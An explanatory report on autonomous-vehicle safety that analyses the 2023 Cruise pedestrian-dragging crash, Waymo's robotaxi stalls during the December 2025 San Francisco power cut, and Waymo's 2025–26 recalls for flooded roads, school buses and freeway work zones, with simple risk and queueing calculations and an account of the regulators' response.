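The car's cameras showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never linked them to a person. A monitor for mechanical trouble ended the dragging. Her body held back the car, a wheel slipped, and the difference in rotation between the wheels grew until the software registered degraded performance and stopped the car. Otherwise, the car could have kept moving for up to 100 feet to find a place to pull over. The monitor did not need to recognise a person because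 it responded to a physical effect of her being there.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. In ISO 21448 terms, a person lying on the ground in front of the bumper was a triggering condition, and the hazard came from the intended design.

### When it is safer to stay put

Pulling over after a collision is often sensible, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash and obstruct fire engines and buses. Cruise had drawn heavy criticism for robotaxis that blocked streets, and Koopman suggests this may have encouraged its designers to keep the cars moving.

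The choice depends on two probabilities. Let *q* be the probability that somebody is under or against the car, and *D* the harm of driving off in that case. Let *r* be the probability that other traffic hits the car while it waits for help, and *C* the harm of that. If pulling over removes the traffic risk entirely, it is the safer choice only when

*qD* < *rC*.

Suppose that the two harms are equally bad and that a car waiting for a minute on a slow city street has a one in 10,000 chance of being hit. Pulling over is right only if the chance that somebody is under or against the car is lower than that. After a scrape with another car, it may well be lower. After a collision with an unidentified object that could be a pedestrian, it might be one in ten or one in two, and no realistic traffic risk on a street with a 25 mph limit is that high.

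Cruise's fallback was therefore safe only if nobody was under or against the car. The software did not check this directly. It relied on the estimated point of impact, which depended on sensors that could hardly detect anything close to the bumper. A minimal risk condition minimizes risk only if the system has identified the situation correctly. As Koopman notes, the SAE definition does not imply that the risk remaining after the stop is the lowest available.

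Koopman would make staying still the default. The car should move only when the position of every nearby pedestrian and cyclist is unambiguous, including anyone who may be underneath. Otherwise, it should wait for remote assistance, the staff who advise a driverless vehicle from a distance. Cruise's assistants in Arizona were connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over by then. If it had waited a few seconds, they would at least have had a chance to intervene.

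It is less certain that the remote assistants would have used it well. According to interview notes that Quinn Emanuel cites, one assistant saw the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and heard the bumps. Yet remote assistance also described the event as a "minor collision", and Cruise's incident team first rated it accordingly. This is another reason the default matters. If the car stays still until someone clears it to move, a confused or slow assistant delays the car, whereas under Cruise's rule the car moved before anyone could assess the scene.

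The drawback of waiting is that the same rule would also stop the car after it hit a cardboard box or a traffic cone. But most of the blockages that had annoyed people in San Francisco did not begin with a collision, so the rule would not have applied to them. Cruise could have kept its cars from blocking streets when they were merely confused and still made them stay put after hitting something that might be a person.

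### One crash in five million miles

The day after the crash, Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick fix. Chief executive Kyle Vogt and the chief operating officer decided against it. They thought the data did not justify a shutdown, given the cars' overall safety record, and Vogt called the crash an extremely rare "edge case".

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which the company sent to federal regulators a month later, estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur "every 10 million - 100 million miles of driving on average". Cruise based the estimate on three weeks of reviewing old driving data and running simulations. The filing does not show the calculation, and a tenfold range is wide, but the estimate is at least plausible. The cars had driven a little over five million miles in total, so Cruise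 should have expected about 0.5 crashes of this kind by then at the higher rate and 0.05 at the lower. The chance of having had at least one was about 39% and 5%, respectively.

The crash alone is much weaker evidence about the rate. One event in five million miles is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a rate anywhere from one in 0.9 million miles to one in about 200 million. Vogt was right that the circumstances were rare, but five million miles was far too short a record to show how rare they were.

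Whether a crash counts as rare also depends on the size of the fleet. The recall covered 950 sets of driving software. If 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, they would cover 10 million miles in about three and a half months and 100 million in just under three years. The company could therefore expect such a crash every few months or years, even though a passenger might never come close to one in a lifetime of rides.

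### The rule of three

Before 2 October, Cruise could say that its cars had driven about five million miles without injuring a pedestrian. How much such a record proves follows from a short calculation. Suppose that crashes of a given kind happen independently of one another, at a constant rate of λ per mile. The probability of driving *n* miles without one is then

P(no crash in *n* miles) = e^(−λ*n*).

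If λ is large, a clean record would be a surprising piece of luck. Statisticians usually draw the line at a 5% chance. Setting e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05 gives λ*n* = ln 20, which is very nearly 3. So after *n* miles with no crash, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about

λ < 3/*n*.

Five million clean miles therefore rule out only rates above one in 1.7 million miles. That record was consistent with a rate six times as high as the worse end of Cruise's later estimate. Showing by driving alone that the rate is below one in 10 million miles takes 30 million clean miles, and showing that it is below one in 100 million takes 300 million. The imaginary fleet of 950 cars would need about ten and a half months to drive the first distance and more than eight and a half years to drive the second.

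Even a good system can easily fail this test. If its true rate is one crash in 20 million miles, half the target rate of one in 10 million, its chance of driving 30 million miles without a crash is e^(−1.5), or 22%. A single crash raises the required distance from 30 million miles to about 47 million.

The calculation also assumes that the rate stays constant, which fails whenever the software changes. Strictly, the mileage count would have to restart with every new version, but a developer that releases an update each month would then never finish, and small changes don't justify a full restart. If an update affects only how the car parks, the car's record in crossing intersections is probably still good evidence. But somebody has to show that the update doesn't affect anything else, and that takes analysis of the software rather than more miles. Evidence is also limited to the conditions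 in which it was collected. A million miles on quiet suburban roads provides little evidence of how the car will handle a crowded crossing at night, just as Ariane 4's flights provided little evidence about Ariane 5's trajectory.

### Finding the case without driving

Developers can reply that road testing is slow because it has to wait for a rare crash to occur. They can instead stage the crash in simulation or on a test track with a dummy, so that every run tests the behaviour.

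The rule of three then applies to runs instead of miles. If a simulated car never drives off in 300 runs where it hits a person who ends up low in front of it, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate in that condition is 3/300, or 1%. If the condition arises once in 10 million miles, the combined rate is below one in a billion miles, which no fleet could show by driving.

Cruise's own inquiry supports this reply. According to the recall filing, the affected software dated back to October 2021 and every unit had the defect, so two years of driving had not revealed it. Once the company knew what to look for, it could simulate similar situations and estimate their frequency within weeks.

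But a simulation tests only what engineers design it to test, and its models must be accurate wherever errors would change the result. This one had to reproduce how the car's own body blocks its lidar and how a person's limbs lie after a collision. If the simulator had given the collision software the person's exact position, the software would have reported a frontal impact every time, and the car would have passed all 300 runs. The runs also have to vary as real crashes do, because they provide no evidence about the raised leg if none of them includes it.

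Somebody also has to think of the case. Koopman quotes Cruise staff who called it "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical" to expect the car to keep track of a pedestrian through such a collision. Analysts could have identified the hazard without predicting the full, far-fetched sequence, in which a driver didn't brake for a pedestrian stuck in traffic and threw them into the next lane. They could have started with the fallback of pulling over, listed what has to be true for it to be safe, and asked what would happen if somebody was under the car. People can end up there in many ways, such as falling off a bicycle or slipping at the kerb, and the danger of driving off is the same in each.

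For a hazard that analysts can identify, this kind of analysis followed by staged tests is far better evidence than mileage. Mileage is still useful because real driving includes hazards nobody has identified and conditions the simulator gets wrong. It lets analysts put an upper bound on the rate of harm from all causes, which no list of scenarios can do. After five million miles, though, that bound is too loose to be very informative about serious injuries, and a developer can't use such a record to prove that a particular danger is negligible.

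### The remedy and the permit

Cruise updated its collision detection software and said that a car with the update would have remained stationary on 2 October. The company installed the update in the test cars that still had a human supervisor, and promised to install it in the driverless fleet before that fleet returned to the road. The filing has no explanation of how the new software determines when to stay still, so outsiders cannot judge from it how the car would behave if the person were lying in a different position. Test driving could not have confirmed the fix in any reasonable time either, because of the mileage required under the rule of three.

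The recall dealt only with what the car does after a collision. The filing proposed no changes to address the robotaxi's speeding up towards a woman in its lane or its failure to respond to the collision developing beside it. NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, had opened a wider investigation into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. It cited two crash reports involving pedestrians and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

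California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing two grounds. First, the car's behaviour raised concerns that Cruise's vehicles could not respond safely in incidents involving a pedestrian. Second, at a meeting the day after the crash, Cruise had failed to disclose that the car had moved again with the pedestrian underneath.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew of the dragging before Cruise briefed its regulators. Staff planned to play a 45-second video that showed everything and let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. Journalists got a video that ended before the dragging, along with a statement that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after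 the impact. Cruise kept giving out that statement for hours after its leaders knew it was untrue. The lawyers did not find that anyone had set out to mislead the regulators, but they had interviewed only Cruise's people.

Koopman thinks the failure to disclose, more than the crash, was arguably the main reason operations had to shut down. It is unclear from the order which mattered more, since either ground could support a suspension. Honest briefings might have saved some of the regulators' trust, but they would not have made the fallback safer, and the collision software would still have needed a recall.

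Cruise halted its driverless cars everywhere on 26 October. Vogt resigned, and Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff. The state's utilities regulator, which licenses paid rides, ordered Cruise to explain why it should not be penalized for incomplete and misleading statements, and Cruise offered $75,000 to settle. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024), the company resumed driving on 14 May 2024 with human supervisors in the cars.

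## Waymo's robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut

During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, robotaxis run by Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, stopped at dark traffic lights to wait for a remote assistant. So many waited at once that they held up transit vehicles, firefighters and an ambulance. Cruise's robotaxi, by contrast, had driven off before its remote assistants could assess the scene in the same city.

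A substation fire had cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in San Francisco, Fortune reported. Most of the public figures about the fleet come from Waymo (2026), the company's answers to questions from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). Two weeks later, the city's transport agency (SFMTA) replied on behalf of itself and the fire, police and emergency departments in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

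### A rule that relied on a quick answer

Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then takes a turn. The car usually crosses without human help. Sometimes the software sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, and the car waits until someone answers, "which usually happens promptly", according to Waymo.

The rule keeps a car out of a junction when it is unsure, however long an assistant takes to answer. But the car also shouldn't obstruct the road for long, and the rule prevents that only if an assistant is free. That depends on how many other cars need help at the same time, which no single car can control.

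| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic signals go dark |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| about 3 pm | Waymo starts returning cars to its depots because its own facilities have lost power |
| about 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above their usual volume |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a stalled Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
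| 5:32 pm | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, where a Waymo car blocks one of their units |
| 5:46 pm | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive about the blocked fire truck |
| about 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6–8 pm | The city receives more reports of stuck cars than at any other time that day |
| 8:24 pm | The chief executive tells the mayor that all the locations are clear |

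The mayor's messages come from Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), and the other times from the two filings.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the area without power. They had 1,593 stops, just under two per car on average, that lasted two minutes or more and in which, by the CPUC's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to move the car by hand in the rest. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, puts that number at 63 or more, just under 4% of the stops, in its account of a hearing that city supervisors held in March 2026. SFCTA also wrongly describes the stops as 1,500 stalled robotaxis, and a state senator's press release later repeated the error.

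Waymo cautions that the total number of long stops includes ordinary delays, such as those at a congested merge. The company's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, the cars would have made at least three-quarters of those crossings without one. So the software handled most dark signals, as Waymo maintains, and the trouble came from a minority of crossings.

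The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stalled Waymo cars blocked public transit, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers were also handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders had moved its cars themselves, while the city had records of at least four. SFMTA thinks its counts are too low because staff put their normal duties ahead of paperwork.

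### How the backlog builds up

At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to cars, so the following figures are assumed, except for the 829 cars. Suppose that 70 operators are on duty and each request takes 30 seconds, so together they can clear 140 requests a minute. When the power goes out, each of the 829 cars needs a confirmation every five minutes. That makes about 166 requests a minute, so the backlog grows by about 26 a minute.

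It would pass 750 within half an hour if the cars kept sending requests at that rate. But a car that is already waiting sends no new ones, so the backlog levels off. Let *N* be the number of cars, *c* the number of requests the assistants can clear per minute, and *m* the minutes a car drives between requests. When the assistants are overloaded, the moving cars generate exactly *c* requests a minute, so *cm* cars are moving and the others are standing:

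cars standing = *N* − *cm*, average stop = *N*/*c* − *m* minutes.

With the figures above, 700 cars are moving and 129 are stopped, each for about 55 seconds, including the 30 seconds the answer takes. That is an annoyance, but it would not bring a city's traffic to a halt. However, the result is very sensitive to the assumptions.

| Driving time between requests | Time per answer | Cars standing | Average stop |
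|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 30 seconds | about 40 | 0.5 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 30 seconds | 129 | 0.9 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 30 seconds | 549 | 3.9 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 60 seconds | 479 | 6.8 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 60 seconds | 689 | 9.8 minutes |

In the first row, the assistants keep up. If they take twice as long to answer and the cars need answers five times as often, most of the fleet stops. Both changes are plausible as a blackout spreads, because more signals fail and assistants need longer to judge a junction full of confused drivers. The example overstates the load in one respect, because the 829 cars were not all in the area at the same time.

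In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, suggested another way delays could multiply. Pictures from that evening showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If assistants take requests in order of arrival, they may clear a car to go while the car in front of it is still waiting, so the cleared car still can't move. Someone has to work out which car to free first, which is hard in a system that treats every car as independent. Smith offered this as speculation, and Waymo has not published enough to confirm it.

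The power cut also weakened safeguards that should have limited the damage. According to SFCTA, Waymo also blamed the surge in requests for slow answers on the emergency hotline. Some of the company's facilities had lost power two hours before the surge began. Engineers call this a common cause, meaning a single event that disables several parts of a system at once, including parts meant to back each other up. Ariane 5's twin guidance units failed together because they ran the same software. Waymo's cars also shared software, but the problem in the power cut was that too few people were available to respond.

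### Why an assessment of one car misses the hazard

Suppose an analyst uses ISO 26262 to rate the hazard of a single robotaxi waiting a few minutes at a dark junction. The analyst could reasonably choose S1 for severity, because other drivers can usually see a stationary car and go around it, and E1 for exposure, because large blackouts are rare. Even with the worst controllability rating, C3, the three ratings add up to only 5, so the hazard gets no integrity level.

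Averaging over time also hides the problem. Suppose that on an ordinary day each car has a 1% chance of being stopped and waiting for an answer at any given moment. If the cars are independent, about eight of the 829 are waiting at a time, and practically never more than 30. Ten hours of blackout a year, with half the cars waiting, would raise a car's average chance of waiting only from 1% to about 1.06%, because those hours are about 0.1% of the year. An analyst looking at one car would hardly notice the increase, but during those ten hours more than 400 cars are stopped in the streets instead of about eight.

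Such an assessment does not include fleet size, although whether the fallback works depends on it. Even under the conditions in the last row of the table, 200 cars would send no more than about 67 requests a minute, and the 70 assistants could handle 70. Waymo's precaution could therefore have been sound for years and then become unsound because the company put more cars on the road, without any change to the cars' software.

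The severity rating also misses some harm, because it covers only injuries to people in or near the car. The person at greatest risk on 20 December may have been a patient waiting for an ambulance some streets away. A 40-minute delay can be fatal in some emergencies, though neither the city nor Waymo reports what happened to this patient.

The blackout could also have cut the mobile network. Smith pointed out that without a wireless connection the cars could not have received remote help, and said he did not know whether Waymo had a backup for the mobile networks. Hiring more remote assistants would not help if the cars lost their connection.

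### Requirements for a whole fleet

The operator could limit how many cars may stand in traffic at once. If the average stop may last at most *w* minutes, rearranging the formula gives the largest fleet that the assistants can support:

*N* ≤ *c*(*m* + *w*).

With 140 answers a minute, two minutes between requests and a limit of one minute per stop, the cap is 420 cars, of which 140 are standing at any moment. If 829 cars are in the area, the operator has to send about half of them elsewhere or find more assistants. These numbers are invented, but a real operator can measure all of them, and a drill would show how *c* and *m* change when the signals fail. The cap also has to apply to small areas, because 140 cars spread across a city do less damage than 20 around a fire station.

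A second requirement would specify what a car does when its request for help gets no answer, and this default has to work without a connection. Letting the car cross anyway after a minute would clear the road, but the software sends a request when its confidence is low, so some of those crossings could end in a collision. Pulling over at the kerb would usually be better, as would sending the request early enough that the car never has to wait in the junction. In the Cruise crash, the car should have stayed put because it had just hit something that might have been a person. At a dark signal, a short move to the kerb is much less dangerous, and the harm of standing still increases with the number of cars doing it.

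Smith has argued for four years that the SAE definition of a minimal risk condition needs a lower limit on what counts as one. An SAE level 4 vehicle must reach such a condition without human help, while at level 3 a person has to be ready to take over. Smith thinks a car that merely pauses in a live traffic lane, in a way that a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3. A lower limit would stop a company from treating "wait in the lane" as a finished fallback, though it would not shorten the queue.

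The operator also needs a trigger for clearing the streets, and it has to fire early. On 20 December, Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 pm, but the city received most of its reports in the two hours after that. The cars still had to reach a depot or a parking space, often through more dark junctions, where they could need more confirmations. A trigger based on the waiting time would have fired at around 5 pm at the earliest, when the assistants were already falling behind, but one based on the number of dark signals could have fired hours earlier.

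An early trigger could deprive people of rides unnecessarily, because many outages stay small, and Waymo says its confirmation rule worked in those. Fortune spoke to one resident who needed a car to the airport because his train station had closed. Smith later made a similar point about large public events, saying that if robotaxis become part of the transport system, somebody has to get the night janitor home and the emergency room technician to the hospital. A graded trigger would disrupt service less. The operator could first stop sending empty cars into the area, then refuse new rides there, and withdraw the remaining cars only if waiting times kept rising.

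### An outdated precaution or a missing plan

Waymo said that it introduced the confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" in its early days, that they worked in smaller outages, and that it had not yet adapted them to its present scale. In its filing, the company called the outage "a novel challenge" and saw no safety or reliability issue that the CPUC needed to address in its current rulemaking.

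Critics blamed Waymo's planning. Philip Koopman, whose analysis of the Cruise crash appears above, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". He said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have problems. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), he said regulators should demand proof that the company could handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, wanted rules guaranteeing backup remote staff in a catastrophic failure. Smith described the conditions as unusual but "still foreseeable". He and a colleague had already called for emergency plans that cover overwhelmed remote assistants and lost communications.

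The two accounts describe the same mechanism, and Waymo's convincingly explains why the cars sent so many requests, but not why nobody had recalculated the demand on its assistants as the fleet grew. Waymo knew how many cars and assistants it had, and a blackout is an obvious case to test in a city with San Francisco's history of earthquakes. Similarly, ispace changed its landing site without rechecking a rule that depended on the terrain.

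The hotline's failure is even harder to attribute to novelty. During an earlier emergency on 8 June 2025, dispatchers called it five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response, according to SFMTA. The mayor had to text Waymo that time too. By the power cut six months later, the company had already had a clear warning that its emergency contact could fail under load.

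Koopman's rule for suspending service is too strict if taken literally. The city had logged six incidents on the Saturday before the outage, so a company that suspended service whenever a car got stuck would hardly ever operate. But he is right that Waymo acted late. It had seen dark signals since noon, and its own facilities had lost power by about 3 pm, but it did not suspend service until nearly an hour after the surge in requests began.

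### What Waymo changed

Waymo set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so its staff can act sooner. It can also mark a region as having a blackout, so the cars have more context and send fewer requests. At the March hearing, product director Chinmay Jain said that in a regional outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo also told the supervisors that it had trained more hotline staff and now sorted problems by urgency. Its incident response manager, Sam Cooper, conceded that "we did not perform well" and said a line would always be open during large-scale events (KTVU, *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*).

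Alerting cars to a blackout raises *m*, the time between requests, and is probably the most effective single change for this hazard. It also removes a human check at junctions that the software previously classed as uncertain. Waymo has published no measurements of how safely its cars cross dark junctions without that check. The update also addresses only dark signals. An earthquake, a flood or a large crowd could make hundreds of cars request help from the same pool of people for other reasons. If the mobile network failed early, some cars might never receive the message that they were in a blackout.

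San Francisco had more traffic trouble on 4 July 2026, when over 100,000 people came to watch the fireworks. *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie, in a letter to the state's transportation secretary, attributed much of the resulting gridlock to Waymo cars. He cited reports that the manual override, which lets first responders move a car, had not worked as designed. The available accounts do not establish whether a backlog of requests contributed, but they show that mass stoppages can happen without a citywide power cut.

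### What the city and the state have asked for

In its February filing, the city asked regulators to require an emergency plan from every driverless operator, with stricter requirements for larger fleets. Companies would have to consult local agencies on the plan, test it in exercises, and update it whenever they add cars or territory. The city also wanted data on the number, length and location of long stops, which it needs to tell whether cars tend to block the same fire station or transit line. Lurie's July letter also demanded a working override and proof that the cars can handle large-scale incidents.

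At a conference on 9 January 2026, Waymo's representative declined to give the CPUC the number of stalled cars or a timeline, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. The judge in charge then ordered companies to justify any confidentiality claims in detail and submit full answers under seal, according to a CPUC ruling. Waymo published its totals at the end of the month but not the duration or location of each stop.

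The commission has since moved faster on expansion than on emergency planning. Its staff approved a Waymo filing, effective 14 August (CPUC, 2026). The approval allows wider service in the Bay Area and Los Angeles and new service in Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). The city had warned that companies cooperate best while a permit decision is pending. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal from September, covers exemptions, permit reinstatement, disclosure of the ODD, airports and purpose-built vehicles, but not emergency planning. It takes effect only if the commissioners vote for it.

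The legislature has gone further with SB 1246, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026 and which takes effect in July 2028 (GovBuddy, *SB 1246*, 2026). An earlier law already requires companies to answer their emergency hotline within 30 seconds and to direct their fleet away from an area within two minutes of an official's message. The new act requires manufacturers to notify local authorities immediately of their fleet's location and status in a fleetwide failure, and to send technicians to cars that they cannot recover remotely. An early draft, summarised in a California Legislature analysis, would have given companies five minutes to clear a car that could still drive and 30 minutes for one that needed a crew or a tow. The final act instead has the Department of Motor Vehicles issue guidelines on how quickly technicians should arrive.

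SB 1246 also requires enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions, and enough staff to respond immediately to every request. Each manufacturer works out this maximum from its own operational design, hazard analysis and capacity planning. The requirement therefore depends on the quality of the risk assessment, and if the analysis considers cars one at a time, the maximum will be far too low. The duty to respond immediately does not apply during wider telecommunications failures outside the manufacturer's control. A severe earthquake could cause such a failure, and the cars would then have to get out of the way without a response from remote staff.

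## Floods, school buses and closed freeways: Waymo's recalls of 2025 and 2026

Anyone designing a driverless car can foresee flooded roads, stopped school buses and closed freeway lanes. Waymo's cars handled all three badly enough to cause three recalls between December 2025 and June 2026. In a recall, a manufacturer reports a safety defect to the federal regulator NHTSA and explains its planned remedy. Because Waymo owns all its cars, the remedy can be new software or a change to where and when they drive. A single car could make any of these mistakes by itself, whereas the power cut in San Francisco became serious because so many cars needed help at once.

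| Condition | Did the car detect it? | What the car did | Where the gap lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded road, San Antonio | Yes | Slowed and drove in | Choice of response |
| Stopped school bus | Yes | Slowed or stopped, then drove on too early | Specification, which let one rule override another |
| Closed freeway ramps, Phoenix | No | Drove past the closure signs | Perception |
| Coned-off freeway lanes, San Francisco Bay Area | Not always | Drove between the cones | Perception and the ranking of hazards |

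### The car that slowed down and drove into the water

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* reports that this happened in San Antonio during severe weather. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars because, on higher-speed roads, they could slow without stopping when they detected a lane that might be too flooded to cross.

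The designers had foreseen floods and the sensors had detected this one, so the problem was how the car responded. The filing gives no cause, but its wording suggests that the cars stopped for such water on slower roads. If so, the designers probably chose the weaker response for fast roads because another driver may hit a car that stops there.

Slowing down helps in shallow water, where the main danger is aquaplaning, which happens when tyres moving at speed ride up on a film of water and lose contact with the road. It does little against deep water, which lifts a car at any speed. For example, a 2,200-kilogram car might have a flat, watertight underside of 8 square metres, 15 centimetres above the road. (These are round figures, not Waymo's.) In 30 centimetres of still water, it displaces 1.2 cubic metres, so the water supports 1,200 kilograms and the tyres press on the road with less than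 half their usual force. The car floats at a depth of about 43 centimetres.

### Stopping on a fast road or entering the water

The danger of stopping depends on how fast the drivers behind are going and how far they can see. Suppose a driver takes 2.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared on a wet road. The driver needs 40 metres to stop from 25 mph, 77 metres from 40 mph and 157 metres from 65 mph. If rain limits the view to 100 metres, a driver at 25 or 40 mph stops in time, but one at 65 mph hits the stationary car at more than 50 mph.

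Let *e* be the chance that entering the water seriously hurts somebody, and *s* the chance that stopping does. Stopping is right when *e* > *s*. The figures in the next table are invented, but they show how the right choice depends on both depth and speed.

| Depth, with risk of entering slowly | 25 mph road (stopping: 1 in 100,000) | 40 mph road (stopping: 1 in 10,000) | 65 mph road (stopping: 1 in 1,000) |
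|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm (1 in 1,000,000) | Drive on | Drive on | Drive on |
| 15 cm (1 in 20,000) | Stop | Drive on | Drive on |
| 30 cm (1 in 200) | Stop | Stop | Stop |

The car usually can't measure the depth, because muddy water hides the road surface. Suppose the water is 30 centimetres deep with probability *p* and otherwise harmless. The car should then stop when *p*/200 > *s*, or when *p* exceeds 0.2% on the 25 mph road, 2% on the 40 mph road and 20% on the 65 mph road. A weaker response on faster roads can therefore be reasonable. But on a 40 mph road, the car should drive in only if it assigns a probability of at least 98% to the water being harmless, and it can't do that when it has just classed the water as possibly impassable.

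Designers can also make stopping safer. A car that detects water early can brake gently with its hazard lights on, turn into a side road or stop at the kerb, all of which lower *s*. A car that stops short of the water may also warn the drivers behind, who are heading for it too.

The San Antonio car was empty, which complicates the comparison between stopping and entering the water. Stopping endangers the people behind the car, but nobody inside can drown if it drives in. A designer who counted only injuries to road users might send empty cars into the water, overlooking the danger to rescuers who wade out to check for passengers and to people downstream if the car floats away.

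### Two rules that conflicted at the school bus

American drivers must stop for a school bus that shows flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, and wait until children have finished getting on or off. Waymo's cars recognised such buses and began to obey this rule, but then drove on too early because of a second rule against holding up priority vehicles, including school buses.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains how the two rules came into conflict. The second rule had been in the software for some time without causing this problem. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, when a car was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes determined that the car was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle and moved it to clear the path.

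NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an event in Atlanta on 22 September, when a Waymo car came out of a side street towards the right side of the bus and stopped. It then drove round the front of the bus, past the crossing arm and close to the children getting off, and continued down the other side past the stop arm.

Each rule is sensible on its own, but the specification was incomplete because it didn't always give staying stopped priority when the two conflicted. The omission was harmless while the software rarely predicted that a stopped school bus was trying to move, but the new prediction method broke that unstated assumption. Ariane 5 failed in a similar way, when unchanged code received different input values. Waymo's remedy gave waiting for the bus priority over clearing its path.

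A simulation test run on every release could have caught this fault. The simulated car would wait beside a stopped school bus in many different positions, and would fail if it moved before the bus retracted its stop arm. The staged rollout between August and mid-September didn't reveal the fault, perhaps because school buses load only at certain hours, so part of the fleet would meet few of them in a few weeks.

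### Closed ramps and coned-off lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events in spring 2026 in which its cars entered work zones. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them onto closed stretches of freeway. The closures had been planned, so the company could have learned of them from the road authorities without relying on the cars to read the signs.

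On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. According to the filing, the software failed to recognise the work zone, gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. If the second cause applied, a car may have left an open lane to avoid something the software classified as a hazard, and driven towards people on foot.

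In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, a passenger described a ride in May when the car passed construction signs and flashing lights and sped up. Police chased it until it left the freeway and stopped in a residential area. His account is consistent with the car failing to recognize where it was, but we can't tell from it which of the two causes was responsible.

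The remedy addressed both. The new software recognises work zones better, ranks them higher among hazards and slows the car when it may be inside one. Slowing down is the most robust of the three changes because the system doesn't have to be certain that the car is in a work zone. It resembles the general rule of slowing down when the system can't understand the situation, and it limits the harm if the other two changes fail.

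### Risk assessment after release

Engineers mostly use the rating methods in ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 before a system goes into service. Waymo's filings show how the company continues to assess risk once its cars are on the road. Staff monitor the fleet for unwanted behaviour, and engineers look for the cause. A Field Safety Committee can order a software change or restrict where the cars drive. A separate Safety Board then decides whether to declare a recall.

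| | First listed event | First remedy or restriction | Safety Board decides on recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 22 September 2025 | New software, 5–17 November | 2 December |
| Freeway work zones | 11 April 2026 | Freeway restrictions, after a review that began on 20 April | 8 June |
| Flooded roads | 20 April 2026 | Restrictions the same day | 24 April |

The flood response was quick because it needed no new software. For the school bus fault, eight weeks passed between the first known event and the end of the update. NHTSA estimated that the fleet drove about two million miles a week, so the cars covered roughly 16 million miles in that time. Waymo's monitoring had found the first event without being prompted by a police citation or a complaint, but engineers didn't identify the cause until October, after the rate of such events had risen.

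On 30 October the committee ordered a hotfix, a small urgent change, rather than wait for the next scheduled release. Waymo validated the hotfix and then installed it in stages. The filing doesn't describe the tests. Quick fixes carry their own risk because a change to one function can disturb another, as happened with the August release. Installing the fix in stages at least limits the number of cars affected if something goes wrong.

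NHTSA's assessment began with a single media report. The agency reasoned that because Waymo's cars were driving two million miles a week, other cases had very probably occurred already, and it opened an investigation on 17 October. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo about 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented. She asked whether Waymo had stopped driving at school times, whether it had a fix, and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The Safety Board decided on the recall eight days later. By then every affected car already had the new software, so the recall did not change how the cars drove, but it put the defect, its cause and its dates on the public record.

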